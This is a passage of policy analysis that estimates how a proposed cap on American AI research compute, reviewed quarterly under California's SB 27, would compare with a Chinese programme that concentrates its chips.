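Even under a cap, a leading American company could have more research compute than its Chinese counterpart. Parrack puts the American company's total compute at about 3.5 times the Chinese company's and estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If both companies now use half of their compute for research, a 20% cap on the American company would leave it with 1.4 times as much research compute as the Chinese one, down from 3.5 times, and a cap of about 14% would make them equal. At the 5% that AI Futures Project's August proposal leaves for capabilities, the American company would have only about a third as much research compute as the Chinese one.

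The strongest reply is that China might not divide its chips among competing companies. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one developer to match American developers, whatever the national totals. CSIS thought China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

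If China had a tenth of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, its total would have been 1.2 to 1.6 million, a little less than OpenAI's. Putting half of that into a single research programme would have given the programme 600,000 to 800,000. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 available for research at the time, but a 20% cap would have left it with about 349,000. In this case, the cap would have put a united Chinese programme well ahead of any single American company in research compute.

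Such a programme would be hard to assemble because the government would have to take chips from companies that need them for their own customers and connect hardware of different designs across sites. China would also have to catch up before it could take the lead. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, and China's shortage would then matter much more. But a cap could postpone that moment by slowing the growth of American training runs.

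Supporters of a cap answer that the United States could speed up again if China came close. AI Futures Project counts on this, and hopes that China might also choose to slow down for its own safety. But someone would first have to notice that China was catching up, and the evidence might be in models that Chinese companies had not released. Under SB 27, California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no foreign intelligence service, would review the cap once a quarter and decide whether to raise it.
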